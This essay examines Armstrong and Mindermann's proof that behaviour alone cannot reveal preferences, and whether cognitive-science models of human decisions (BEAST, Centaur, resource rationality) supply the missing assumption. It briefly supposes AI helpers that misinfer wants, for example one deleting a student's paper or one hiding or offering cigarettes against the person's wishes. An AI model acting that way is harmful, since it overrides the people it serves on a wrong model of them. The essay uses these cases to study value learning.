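# Ho and Griffiths's models of human decisions as a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann on inferring preferences

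## What did Armstrong and Mindermann prove about inferring preferences?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a machine learning method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a numerical measure of what counts as good, and a program learns behaviour that scores well on it. For many tasks nobody can write that function reliably, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inferring it from demonstrations instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still defines the problem as they did, as inferring the reward function behind an expert's behaviour. The method appeals to researchers who want AI systems to act on human values, because values are hard to spell out and behaviour is easy to record.

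In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that a person's behaviour does not determine what the person wants, even when combined with a preference for simple explanations. Inferring what someone wants therefore requires a further assumption. Cognitive science is a natural place to look for one, and in 2022 Mark Ho and Thomas Griffiths reviewed what cognitive scientists know about how people decide. Their review never mentions Armstrong and Mindermann, so treating it as a reply is an interpretation.

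### Wants, mistakes and planners

Inferring what people want from what they do requires a model of how the two are related. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a behavioural model and remark that a complete one would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Most methods use a much simpler model, in which the person either chooses perfectly or tends to pick better options but makes random mistakes. The second assumption is known as noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality.

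Random mistakes average out over many observations, but systematic ones do not. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A method that allows only for random mistakes will infer that she likes smoking. It may predict very well when she will smoke and still be wrong about what she values.

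Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to treat the general case, in which the observer does not know in advance how rational the person is. Their set-up has four parts:

- A *policy*, written π, is what the person would do in every situation.
- A *reward function*, R, is what the person wants, written as a number between −1 and 1 for each situation and action.
- A *planner*, p, is the process that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's good sense along with all the biases, forgetfulness and bad planning.
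- A *planner-reward pair*, (p, R), is compatible with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy: p(R) = π.

For the smoker, most people would endorse the pair whose reward function ranks being free of cigarettes above smoking them and whose planner describes someone who gives in to cravings. The observer has to find that pair, or one close to it, from π.

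Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly. The observer can already predict every action, so it would learn nothing more by watching. Asking the smoker what she wants would add nothing either, because her answers are part of her policy, and the observer already knows she would say she wants to quit. To treat that statement as evidence of what she wants, the observer must assume that she reports her wants honestly and accurately.

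Researchers knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning before 2018. Doubling every value in a reward function doesn't change the best course of action, so even flawless behaviour fits many reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this ambiguity as harmless because rescaling doesn't change how the person ranks options. An observer can resolve another ambiguity by watching a rational person in enough different environments. More observation can't resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because a full policy already covers every situation the person could meet.

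### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Theorem 1 has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward function, a planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy will turn the reward function into the policy. Suppose someone proposes that the smoker's only desire is to own umbrellas. Her behaviour does not refute this, because her planner might be so defective that it turns a desire for umbrellas into smoking. The observations restrict the combination of her wants and her competence, but neither one separately.

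In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) showed that a machine also cannot play safe by choosing a policy that does tolerably well whatever she wants. They studied a machine that sees its rewards through a channel that may distort them, like a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum. They measured failure by regret, which is how much less the machine earns than it would have under the best possible policy.

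The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose a task lasts ten steps, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the best policy would total 10 and the worst 0. If the machine follows a policy that totals 7, its regret is 10 − 7 = 3. Now reverse the reward function, so that a reward of x becomes 1 − x. The best possible total is still 10, but the same policy now totals 3, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 for any policy, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Therefore, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function that makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

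Armstrong and Mindermann apply this by treating the human planner as the distorting channel. Because Theorem 1 leaves every reward function possible, no amount of observing the smoker can rule out the ones under which the machine does badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without an extra premise. Here the "is" is the behaviour and the "ought" is the reward function. The same gap appears when calculating how likely a policy is given a reward function. This requires averaging over the planners the person might have, and the average is undefined until someone assigns each planner a probability.

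None of this is very surprising. Everitt and colleagues say the same about their own theorem, because if the distortion can be anything, the observed signal has no connection to the true one. These results, called No Free Lunch theorems, usually stop mattering once we assume that simpler explanations are more likely. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the conference that published the paper, found little new in the No Free Lunch part and urged Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize their treatment of simplicity.

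### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A simplicity prior gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs, so one can apply Occam's razor by calculation, at least in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann then present three compatible pairs from which the observer can learn nothing believable about the person. They call such pairs degenerate.

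| Planner | Reward function | What it amounts to for the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing at all and smokes anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants each cigarette at the moment she lights it, and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and unfailingly picks the worst |

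Proposition 7 shows that all three degenerate pairs in the table are within a small constant of the minimum complexity for a compatible pair. In the compatible pair with the shortest program, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy π. A few more instructions turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by attaching a reward of zero or adding a function that returns 1 when an action matches what π would do. If the shortest program is a million bits long and the extra instructions take a hundred, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits.

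Both the proof and the constant depend on the language the programs are written in. A contrived language could encode the true pair as the single symbol 0 and make everything else extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations in short code, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both. Most ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open question. Armstrong and Mindermann also leave the acceptable size of the constant to intuition.

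Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not rule out the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy, since it ignores its input. The other two degenerate pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around this by using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

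Proposition 8, arguably the more troubling result, concerns a different pair. This pair is the one people would endorse, but with every value in the reward function reversed and the planner reversed so that it aims for the worst instead of the best. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same.

In the model of noisy rationality that Evans and colleagues write down, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If one option is worth 5 and another 4, and the noise parameter is 1, the weights are e⁵ ≈ 148.4 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, so the person chooses the first option 148.4 / 203.0 ≈ 73% of the time. If the options are instead worth −5 and −4, and the person favours the worse one, each weight is the exponential of minus the value, which gives the same weights and the same 73%. If the first option is a cigarette and the second is going without, the same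 record of choices supports both a machine that offers her cigarettes and a machine that hides them. The reversed description is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original, and it may even be shorter, because the original is also the reverse of the reversed description.

A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a later post by Armstrong, gave a hardware version of the example. One chess program looks for the highest score, and another looks for the lowest score on a negated scale. If the second program runs on a machine that stores positive and negative numbers the other way round, the same wires are active in the same pattern as in the first. The commenter took this to show that such reward functions exist only in our models, and suggested that good and bad experiences might differ physically in a way the formalism misses. Armstrong agreed that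 a reward function is an interpretation of the agent. But the observer still has to choose between interpretations that call for opposite actions, and he held that simplicity alone is not enough to choose between them.

### The step that is only argued

The results so far are all proved, given a reasonable language, but they do not imply that the pair people would endorse is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann propose this as Conjecture 9 and say that their case for it is mostly qualitative. A formal case would need a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair, which they take to be one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

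Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to think that an endorsed pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. An endorsed pair has to specify how far the person falls short in every situation, and the details are intricate. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the shift seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good pair has to get such details right. The degenerate pairs omit them; under the greedy pair, for example, the person's regret is zero everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of how far someone falls short depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in a 1984 study, and people change their minds about what is rational in a single puzzle after hearing an argument. These judgements therefore seem to add information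 that is not in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have searched for a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour, and have not found one.

The NeurIPS reviewer also questioned this point. The submitted version contained a formal theorem that assumed the verdicts stay complex even for someone who knows the policy, and the reviewer called that assumption strong and unjustified. The authors' explanation persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score, and the claim appears as a conjecture in the finished paper.

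Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that the whole argument would also imply that physicists could not use Occam's razor to find the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann split a policy into planner and reward. Physics has its own degenerate pairs: empty initial conditions with the law "everything that happened, happens", or initial conditions that list all of history with a law that does nothing. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists have also been searching for them for a long time without finishing.

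He also proposed a way the conjecture could be false. The endorsed pair might itself be the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so it would then be slightly longer than the endorsed pair. Proposition 7 doesn't rule this out, and neither does the complexity of the endorsed pair, because the policy is complex too.

Armstrong conceded that the second step, from "degenerate pairs are simple" to "the endorsed pair is less simple", has much weaker formal support than the first. He maintained his position on physics, arguing that physicists want to predict what happens, including in experiments nobody has run, which corresponds to predicting the policy. With unlimited data and computing power they would be finished, whereas someone who knew the smoker's entire policy would still have to decide which parts of it to call mistakes. He supported the conjecture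 with an analogy to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two unrelated, detailed images has to be larger than one that unpacks into only one of them. The endorsed pair unpacks into the policy and a map of the person's biases, so it should be longer, unless some short rule derives the map from the policy, and nobody has found such a rule. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what is in dispute, and the two did not reach agreement.

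Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture remains open, but the sign reversal does not depend on it. Even if the endorsed pair were the shortest, its mirror image would differ in length by only a few symbols, and which of the two was shorter could depend on whether the language has a shorter word for "largest" or for "smallest". Kokotajlo replied that one can build mirror images of physical theories too. That is true, but a physicist who picks the mirror image will usually make the same forecasts, while a machine that picks the wrong sign will work against the person it serves. Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor is ultimately not enough, partly because people would still have to argue about what counts as rational.

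### What they ask for

To infer preferences, a machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This is a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation alone cannot supply. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but they think it is too strong because it ignores bias. Simplicity turned out to be too weak. They hope there is a minimal assumption between the two from which a machine could infer the rest, given enough data. They want it to be minimal because a machine with a wrong model of the person can make disastrous decisions with great confidence. They mention in passing that theories of how people use limited thinking power economically might provide priors over planners, though they expect this to be extremely hard in practice. They also note that people must already share some normative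 assumptions, since people often agree about each other's mistakes.

It is unclear how small the minimum could be. Armstrong has said that two bits of information would exclude the known degenerate pairs, but that others nearly as bad would remain. He added that anyone who kept adding information until no bad pairs were left would in effect have specified the right pair by hand.

An appendix to the paper tries to infer preferences by looking inside the decision process. Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. Either she wants the money, or she wants Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it estimates her chances from Bob's confident manner and calls when they are bad, she wants him to win. But this method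 works only if the part of the algorithm labelled "estimate from the cards" really does that, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

In a short talk in July 2020, Armstrong said he would most like to see a way to "unlock" the research psychologists have already done. The literature is full of statements about what is and isn't a bias, but a machine can't use them until it has enough assumptions to interpret them. He guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest and the remaining 98% easy.

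## What do Ho and Griffiths offer, and in what sense is it a reply?

*Cognitive Science as a Source of Forward and Inverse Models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2022) reviews the psychological research that Armstrong, in his talk two years earlier, had wanted to make usable. Ho and Griffiths wrote it for engineers whose robots and control systems have to deal with people. Cognitive scientists describe human decisions using probability theory, machine learning and reinforcement learning, which these engineers already know, so the engineers should be able to use their results.

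The review covers forward models, which use people's beliefs and goals to predict what they will do, and inverse models, which infer those beliefs and goals from what people do. For example, a driverless car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb could use a forward model to predict whether she will step out if she wants to cross and hasn't seen it. It could use an inverse model to infer from her glance up the road that she wants to cross. The inverse models in the review are mainly those people use to interpret each other, so the car could also use one to predict how she will interpret its slowing down.

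In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a forward model contains a planner, because it turns goals into behaviour, and an inverse model returns something like a reward function. This looks like what Armstrong and Mindermann said was missing, but their 2018 paper is not among the 121 works that Ho and Griffiths cite in their preprint of September 2021. Ho and Griffiths set out to help engineers, and many engineering problems need only a good prediction. A self-driving car that predicts a pedestrian will step out can brake without determining whether stepping out would be a mistake. Whether an action is a mistake matters once a machine is supposed to do what people want instead of predicting what they will do.

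### How well can anyone predict a choice?

Ho and Griffiths judge forward models by accuracy and generalizability. A model is accurate if its predictions match what people do, and generalizable if they still match in situations unlike the ones it was built from. Ho and Griffiths acknowledge that no unified model of human decision-making exists, so an engineer can't simply adopt an existing model of the human planner.

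Much of the evidence on prediction comes from choices between gambles, which researchers can describe completely as a list of payoffs and probabilities. For example, most people prefer getting $0 for certain to an even chance of winning or losing $100, although the two are worth the same on average. In the Choice Prediction Competitions, entrants received data on pairs of gambles and predicted what share of people would choose each gamble in new pairs.

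Psychological models won the 2015 competition, in which entrants built their models on 90 pairs and predicted the choices in another 60. The model to beat was the organisers' own, called BEAST, for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. As Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, describe it, a person chooses gamble A over gamble B when

[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0.

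BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, ST is the average result of playing it a few times in the imagination, and e is random noise. The imagined plays can be biased in four ways. The person may assume the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, attend to whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, or look for the gamble less likely to bring immediate regret. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), the program makes its prediction by simulating 4,000 people who differ in how noisy they are, how many plays they imagine and which biases they lean towards. The 2015 winner was a slightly extended version of BEAST that used no machine learning.

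The next competition, in 2018, gave entrants 210 pairs to learn from and tested them on 60 new ones. Ho and Griffiths present it as a win for generic machine learning, but the organisers' account gives psychology more of the credit. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report that the winning team, which included Griffiths, used a standard learning algorithm but fed it BEAST's predictions, along with 13 features derived from BEAST's assumptions. The winner's predictions correlated with BEAST's at 0.963. A purely psychological entry came second, by a margin that was not statistically significant. The only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th out of 20.

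Plonsky and colleagues also express each entry's accuracy as a number of people. Someone would need to watch about 24 people choose before the average of their choices predicted the next person's choice better than the winning model did. The number was about 23 for the psychological entry and 15 for the one without theory.

Bourgin and colleagues report the errors for both competitions. "Typical error" here means the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points of the share of people who chose a gamble.

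| Model | Typical error, 2015 | Typical error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Best machine learning method given only the gambles | 23.5 | not reported |
| BEAST (updated for 2018) | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Competition winner | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Neural network first trained to imitate BEAST | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The last row is Bourgin and colleagues' own method. They used BEAST to predict choices in tens of thousands of invented problems, trained a network on those predictions, and then adjusted the network with the small amount of human data. They also collected human choices on 13,006 new problems to see how much human data it would take to remove the advantage of training on BEAST's predictions first. With 1% of the training data, the network first trained on BEAST's predictions had a squared error of 0.016, against 0.039 for a network that started from nothing. With all of the training data, the errors were 0.00945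 and 0.00947, so the second network had by then learned from the data nearly everything the first had learned from BEAST.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, tested the theories themselves on a dataset of 9,831 pairs of gambles, which the review rounds up to over 10,000. They took the general form of each classic theory and used a neural network to find the best version of it. In expected utility theory, people multiply the subjective value of each payoff by its probability, and in prospect theory they also distort the probabilities. The most permissive model was an unconstrained network that took both gambles as input and could combine the numbers in any way.

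One of their measures is how often a model fails to predict which gamble most people chose. The best version of expected utility theory was wrong on 18.6% of problems, the best version of prospect theory on 17.7%, and the unconstrained network on 15.2%. With enough data, the network also predicted better than BEAST. Peterson and colleagues then built a mixture of the classic theories, with two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of weighting probabilities, in which the blend depends on the gambles on offer. It was wrong on 15.9% of problems, predicted about as well as the unconstrained network overall, and needed less data to do so. When they tuned it to individual participants, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

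### Prediction since the review

Researchers have not settled how much psychological theory adds when data are plentiful. In the published version of the competition paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) showed on two large datasets that the hybrid that won in 2018 predicts better than neural networks trained on extensive data. The hybrid also predicted well in experiments it had not been trained on. But in Zhu, Peterson and colleagues' *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), a network trained on over 90,000 choices in two-player games outperformed the leading theories of strategic behaviour. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) reports an attempt to extend BEAST to gambles described in words instead of numbers, partly by training on 20,000 choices that BEAST had labelled. Models that used no psychological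 theory predicted better in that setting.

The most ambitious attempt at a general forward model is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Griffiths and many co-authors introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned a large language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur reads a description of an experiment in plain English and predicts what a participant will do next. Even a critical preprint, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, reports that it beat existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

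Critics dispute what that success means. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) removed crucial task information from the text given to Centaur, and it still generally predicted better than the cognitive models. Part of its score must therefore come from patterns in the responses rather than from understanding what participants were asked to do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Researchers quoted in heise online's *Study* pointed out that Centaur has so far succeeded only in laboratory and decision-making experiments, and one doubted that 64% accuracy, its level in some cases, is good.

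*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the most relevant criticism, describing Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because the same method could fit data from any source, human or not, and proposes no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise objects that similar outputs do not establish similar mechanisms. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Centaur estimates the policy. A perfected Centaur would give an observer the full knowledge of behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann assumed at the outset, but the observer would still have to separate what people want from their mistakes.

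### The reply in four steps

The argument that one can construct from the review runs as follows.

1. To infer what people want from what they do, an observer needs an assumption about the planner that behaviour alone does not supply.
2. Cognitive scientists have tested accounts of how people plan, and of how people attribute wants to each other.
3. These accounts can serve as the missing assumption.
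4. An observer who uses them can therefore infer what people want.

The first premise comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, and the competitions support at least the part of the second that concerns planning. The argument depends on what it means for a tested account to "serve as" the assumption.

On a strong reading, the data remove the need for a normative assumption. On this view, psychologists have discovered the planner, which is how people turn wants into actions, by experiment, and anyone who knows it can work backwards from actions to wants. On a weak reading, the observer still adopts a normative assumption on other grounds, and the data fill in its details. The observer might decide that people are making a mistake if they choose differently when someone rewords the same question. Experiments can then show how often people make this mistake, who makes it, and how much the rewording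 changes their choices.

Improving predictions seem to favour the strong reading. BEAST describes a person who cares about money but is misled by a biased imagination, while prospect theory describes one who puts extra weight on losses. If BEAST predicts better, perhaps the data have shown that loss aversion is a mistake rather than a preference.

They have not, because nothing in BEAST's formula shows which of its terms are wants. Suppose gamble A pays $2 more than gamble B on average, but the imagined plays favour B by $5. The sum is −3, so the person will usually choose B. On one interpretation, she wants money and her imagination has misled her, so a machine choosing on her behalf should take A. On another, she also wants to avoid regret and bad surprises, so B suits her better and the machine should take B. The formula and its predictions are the same under both interpretations, so no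 competition could distinguish between them.

This is a small instance of Theorem 1, and it explains why better prediction can't save the strong reading. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already predicts perfectly, so cutting the error from 15% to zero would change nothing. Testing whether a model generalizes doesn't help either, because all compatible pairs predict the same behavior in unfamiliar situations too.

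Psychologists can intervene as well as record choices, but they still need a normative assumption to identify mistakes. A defender of the strong reading could suggest explaining to the person that over a hundred such gambles she would end up richer with A, and seeing whether she changes her mind. If she does, that looks like evidence that choosing B was a mistake. But Armstrong and Mindermann allow a situation to include the person's whole history, so her choice after an explanation is part of her policy, just like the smoker's statement that she wants to quit. The observer still has to assume that explanations improve people's choices instead of merely changing them. Most people would accept that normative assumption in this case.

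Explaining decisions can also be computationally harder than predicting them. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) consider someone who decides whether to buy a car by counting how many of certain features it has, such as being electric or costing less than a set price. A computer can efficiently find a formula that predicts her decisions if it can give each feature any weight. But computer scientists believe that no efficient method can, in general, find a simple, readable formula like hers, in which each feature either counts or doesn't. Unlimited computing power would remove this obstacle but not Armstrong and Mindermann's, because even the readable formula wouldn't show whether she is right to care about the features on her list.

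The weak reading still holds, and under it the review is useful because psychologists measure how far people fall short in particular situations, which is the kind of detail a believable planner needs. If Armstrong was right that the first 2% of the work is the hard part, the models in the review could contribute much to the other 98%.

The observer needs good grounds from the beginning for its assumption about which choices count as errors, because observing more behaviour cannot correct that assumption if it is wrong. The head start that Bourgin and colleagues gave their network was different, because human data gradually replaced BEAST's influence and would have corrected it where it was wrong. The review contains two possible assumptions. One is that people make the best use of limited time, memory and computation, a theory known as resource rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann had cited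 a 2015 paper on it that Griffiths co-wrote. The other is that people are roughly right about what other people want.

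## Can a model of how people choose separate wants from mistakes?

Suppose a woman refuses a coin flip that would win her $110 or lose her $100. Perhaps losses really matter twice as much to her as gains. The bet is then worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −45, and she is right to refuse. Or perhaps every dollar matters equally to her, but she counts losses twice by mistake. The bet is then worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 100 = +5, and a machine acting for her should accept it.

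Like BEAST's formula, prospect theory fits the refusal whether the doubling is a want or an error, because it doesn't distinguish the two. Ho and Griffiths say that the theory gives gains and losses different subjective values, which sounds like a description of wants. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list loss aversion among people's deviations from optimal choice.

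Whether the machine should accept the bet depends on which description is right. If it accepts and losses really do matter double to her, she is 45 worse off by her own measure. If it refuses and the doubling was a mistake, she misses out on 5. Assuming a dollar won is worth the same to her in both cases, the machine should accept only if the probability that she is making a mistake is above 90%.

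### Thinking as a cost

If resource rationality is right, people's mistakes should be the ones that would take too much thought to avoid, which suggests a way to tell mistakes from wants.

Expected utility theory leaves out the effort of working out which option is best. Ho and Griffiths point out that anyone who tried to follow it could end up paralysed, computing every possible outcome. Resource rationality treats each computation as a mental action and weighs its effort against its benefit. At every step, the person can do one more computation, which may improve her estimates, or stop and act on them. This is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical form for a sequence of choices, so researchers can solve for the best sequence of computations. The solution predicts what people will think about, when they will stop and which errors they will make.

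Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, applied this to people choosing between snacks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the model, each moment of looking at a snack gives a noisy reading of how much the person would enjoy it. Suppose a person's estimates for three snacks are 8, 7 and 2. The third is unlikely to overtake the others, so another look at it is probably wasted, but another look at the first or second could change her choice. Callaway and colleagues found that the best strategy is to look at options whose estimated values are both high and uncertain. This strategy accounted reasonably well for where people looked and what they chose.

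The model does separate wants from mistakes, but only if it is given how much the person likes each snack. If she takes the one she likes less after a brief look, she was unlucky in her readings, and looking longer wasn't worth the time. In a similar experiment, described in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, participants rated the snacks from −10 to 10 before choosing, so the researchers already had a measure of their wants. Trusting the ratings is itself a normative assumption, like trusting the smoker when she says she wants to quit.

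### Which explanations survive

Resource rationality excludes every explanation in which people pursue the opposite of what they want, including the anti-greedy pair and the sign reversal. Noisy rationality excludes these too, but resource rationality still allows for systematic mistakes. Resource rationality also excludes the indifferent planner, because a mind that does the same thing whatever it wants is not using its resources well.

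The greedy pair, in which the person wants exactly what she does, still fits her behavior. She would even count as efficient, because she never errs and hardly needs to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a version of this problem themselves. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, perhaps she prefers apples, or perhaps she assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. Seeing a person look back and forth between the options before choosing doesn't rule out such wants, because looking is also an action and the reward function can reward each glance. Excluding that possibility requires a sensible assumption about what people want, which is that they look at snacks to learn about them and not for the pleasure of looking.

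Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that resource rationality "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. They would have the observer expect people to use decision procedures that need little computation and rely on simple mental representations. They would apply the same principle to wants, so the observer would doubt any want that is too hard for the person to work with. A small extension of this idea could exclude the greedy pair, because nobody could remember the right action for every situation.

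This would improve on the simplicity prior, which measures the combined complexity of the planner and reward function, regardless of how it is divided between them. But a penalty on complicated wants would also apply to those that people really have. Caring equally about every dollar is simpler than caring twice as much about losses, so the observer would lean towards calling the woman's refusal a mistake merely because that makes her wants shorter to describe.

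Resource rationality does suggest an experiment for the coin flip. Suppose the woman cares equally about every dollar and knows that half of such bets are worth +$5 to her and half −$5. If she works out each bet, she accepts only the good ones and gains $2.50 on average. If avoiding that effort is worth more than $2.50 to her, she does better to refuse every bet. A resource-rational person might therefore refuse because she hates losses or because she dislikes arithmetic. An observer can do the arithmetic for her. If she still refuses, the theory attributes her refusal to her wants.

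Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something close to this. They would give more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, and link preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful and informed. This normative assumption is attractive and more specific than "people are roughly rational", but it only identifies mistakes that more thinking would fix. Suppose a smoker thinks for an hour, concludes that she should quit and then lights up. Her mistake isn't caused by too little computation. An observer who assumed that she wants whatever she still does after deliberating would conclude that she wants to smoke.

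### Two earlier doubts

Armstrong and Mindermann expected resource rationality to be extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

The objection about evolution applies to some versions of the theory. If a bias counts as rational because it was the best use of brainpower in our ancestors' environment, "best" means best for leaving descendants, and people want many other things. *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, a philosophical defence of the approach (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026), describes the assumption as one about an animal achieving its own goals "or its genes'", without specifying which. The objection doesn't apply to the snack model, which takes its values from the person. But someone who uses the theory to discover what people want can't assume those values are known,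 and taking them from evolution would give the wrong answer.

The practical difficulty is more serious. As Fleig-Goldstein describes the method, researchers assume that people are optimal, look for places where they fall short, and explain each shortfall by a hidden limit. Astronomers did something similar when they explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by predicting an unseen planet, Neptune. In simulations of how people sort objects into categories, for example, a program that tracked ten possible groupings at once did better than one that tracked a single grouping, yet people behave more like the second. Tracking a second grouping would improve the result by only 1–2% of the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so even a little extra mental effort could explain why people don't do it.

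That explanation works because the goal of the task is clearly to predict correctly. If the goal is also unknown, a hidden want can explain the shortfall as well as a hidden limit can. John Anderson, the psychologist who began this style of analysis in 1990, assumed as few limits as possible because he feared that extra ones would let researchers fit anything. Fleig-Goldstein replies that a newly proposed limit should also improve predictions elsewhere, and says that meeting this standard is a challenge for future research. Researchers could use this standard to detect limits invented to fit one experiment, but not an invented want that yields the same predictions everywhere.

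### Learning the planner in the laboratory

Perhaps researchers can avoid the problem by deciding what people want. If an experimenter pays participants for points, their reward function is known, and the experimenter can work out their planner from how they play. An observer can then use that planner to infer what they want elsewhere.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated people. They knew of the impossibility result and wanted to see how much they could learn with a few extra assumptions. Their motivating example is a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who wrongly attributes this to a taste for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student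 can enjoy writing it again.

The twelve simulated people moved around small grids in which some squares were good and others bad. One planned optimally, five had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and the other six were noisier versions of these. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each person's planning on 7,000 grids, with the rewards given as input. They then froze the network and, on 1,000 further grids, adjusted the rewards until its output matched what the person did.

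They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward a machine would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards. They also checked how often each method predicted the person's next move after the walls changed. The last two columns are for a person who underestimates future temptation and gets stuck at small rewards on the way to large ones.

| Method | Reward collected, average of all 12 | Reward collected, tempted person | Moves predicted, tempted person |
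|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learn both together with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The method in the bottom row predicted the tempted person's moves best but learned almost nothing about her wants. Of the five methods, the one that learned from known rewards inferred her wants best, even though it predicted her moves worst. These results illustrate Armstrong and Mindermann's point, since knowing the rewards in some tasks, or assuming that people are nearly optimal, helped the observer in a way that better prediction did not.

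The laboratory route works in this simulation, though imperfectly. The network planned inaccurately. For the simulated person who planned optimally, replacing the network with an exact model of her planning raised the score from 86.9% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from inaccurate planning outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least with the networks they had.

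With real people, the method depends on two assumptions that the simulation made true by design. One is that participants want only the payoff. Suppose an experimenter pays people in cash for coin flips and finds that they weigh losses twice as heavily as gains. If they want only money, the extra weight is a mistake, and the machine will correct for it in every decision. If they also hate losing, the experimenter has recorded a want as a mistake, and the machine will accept bets for them that make them miserable. Raising the stakes can show that people care about the money, but not that they care about nothing else.

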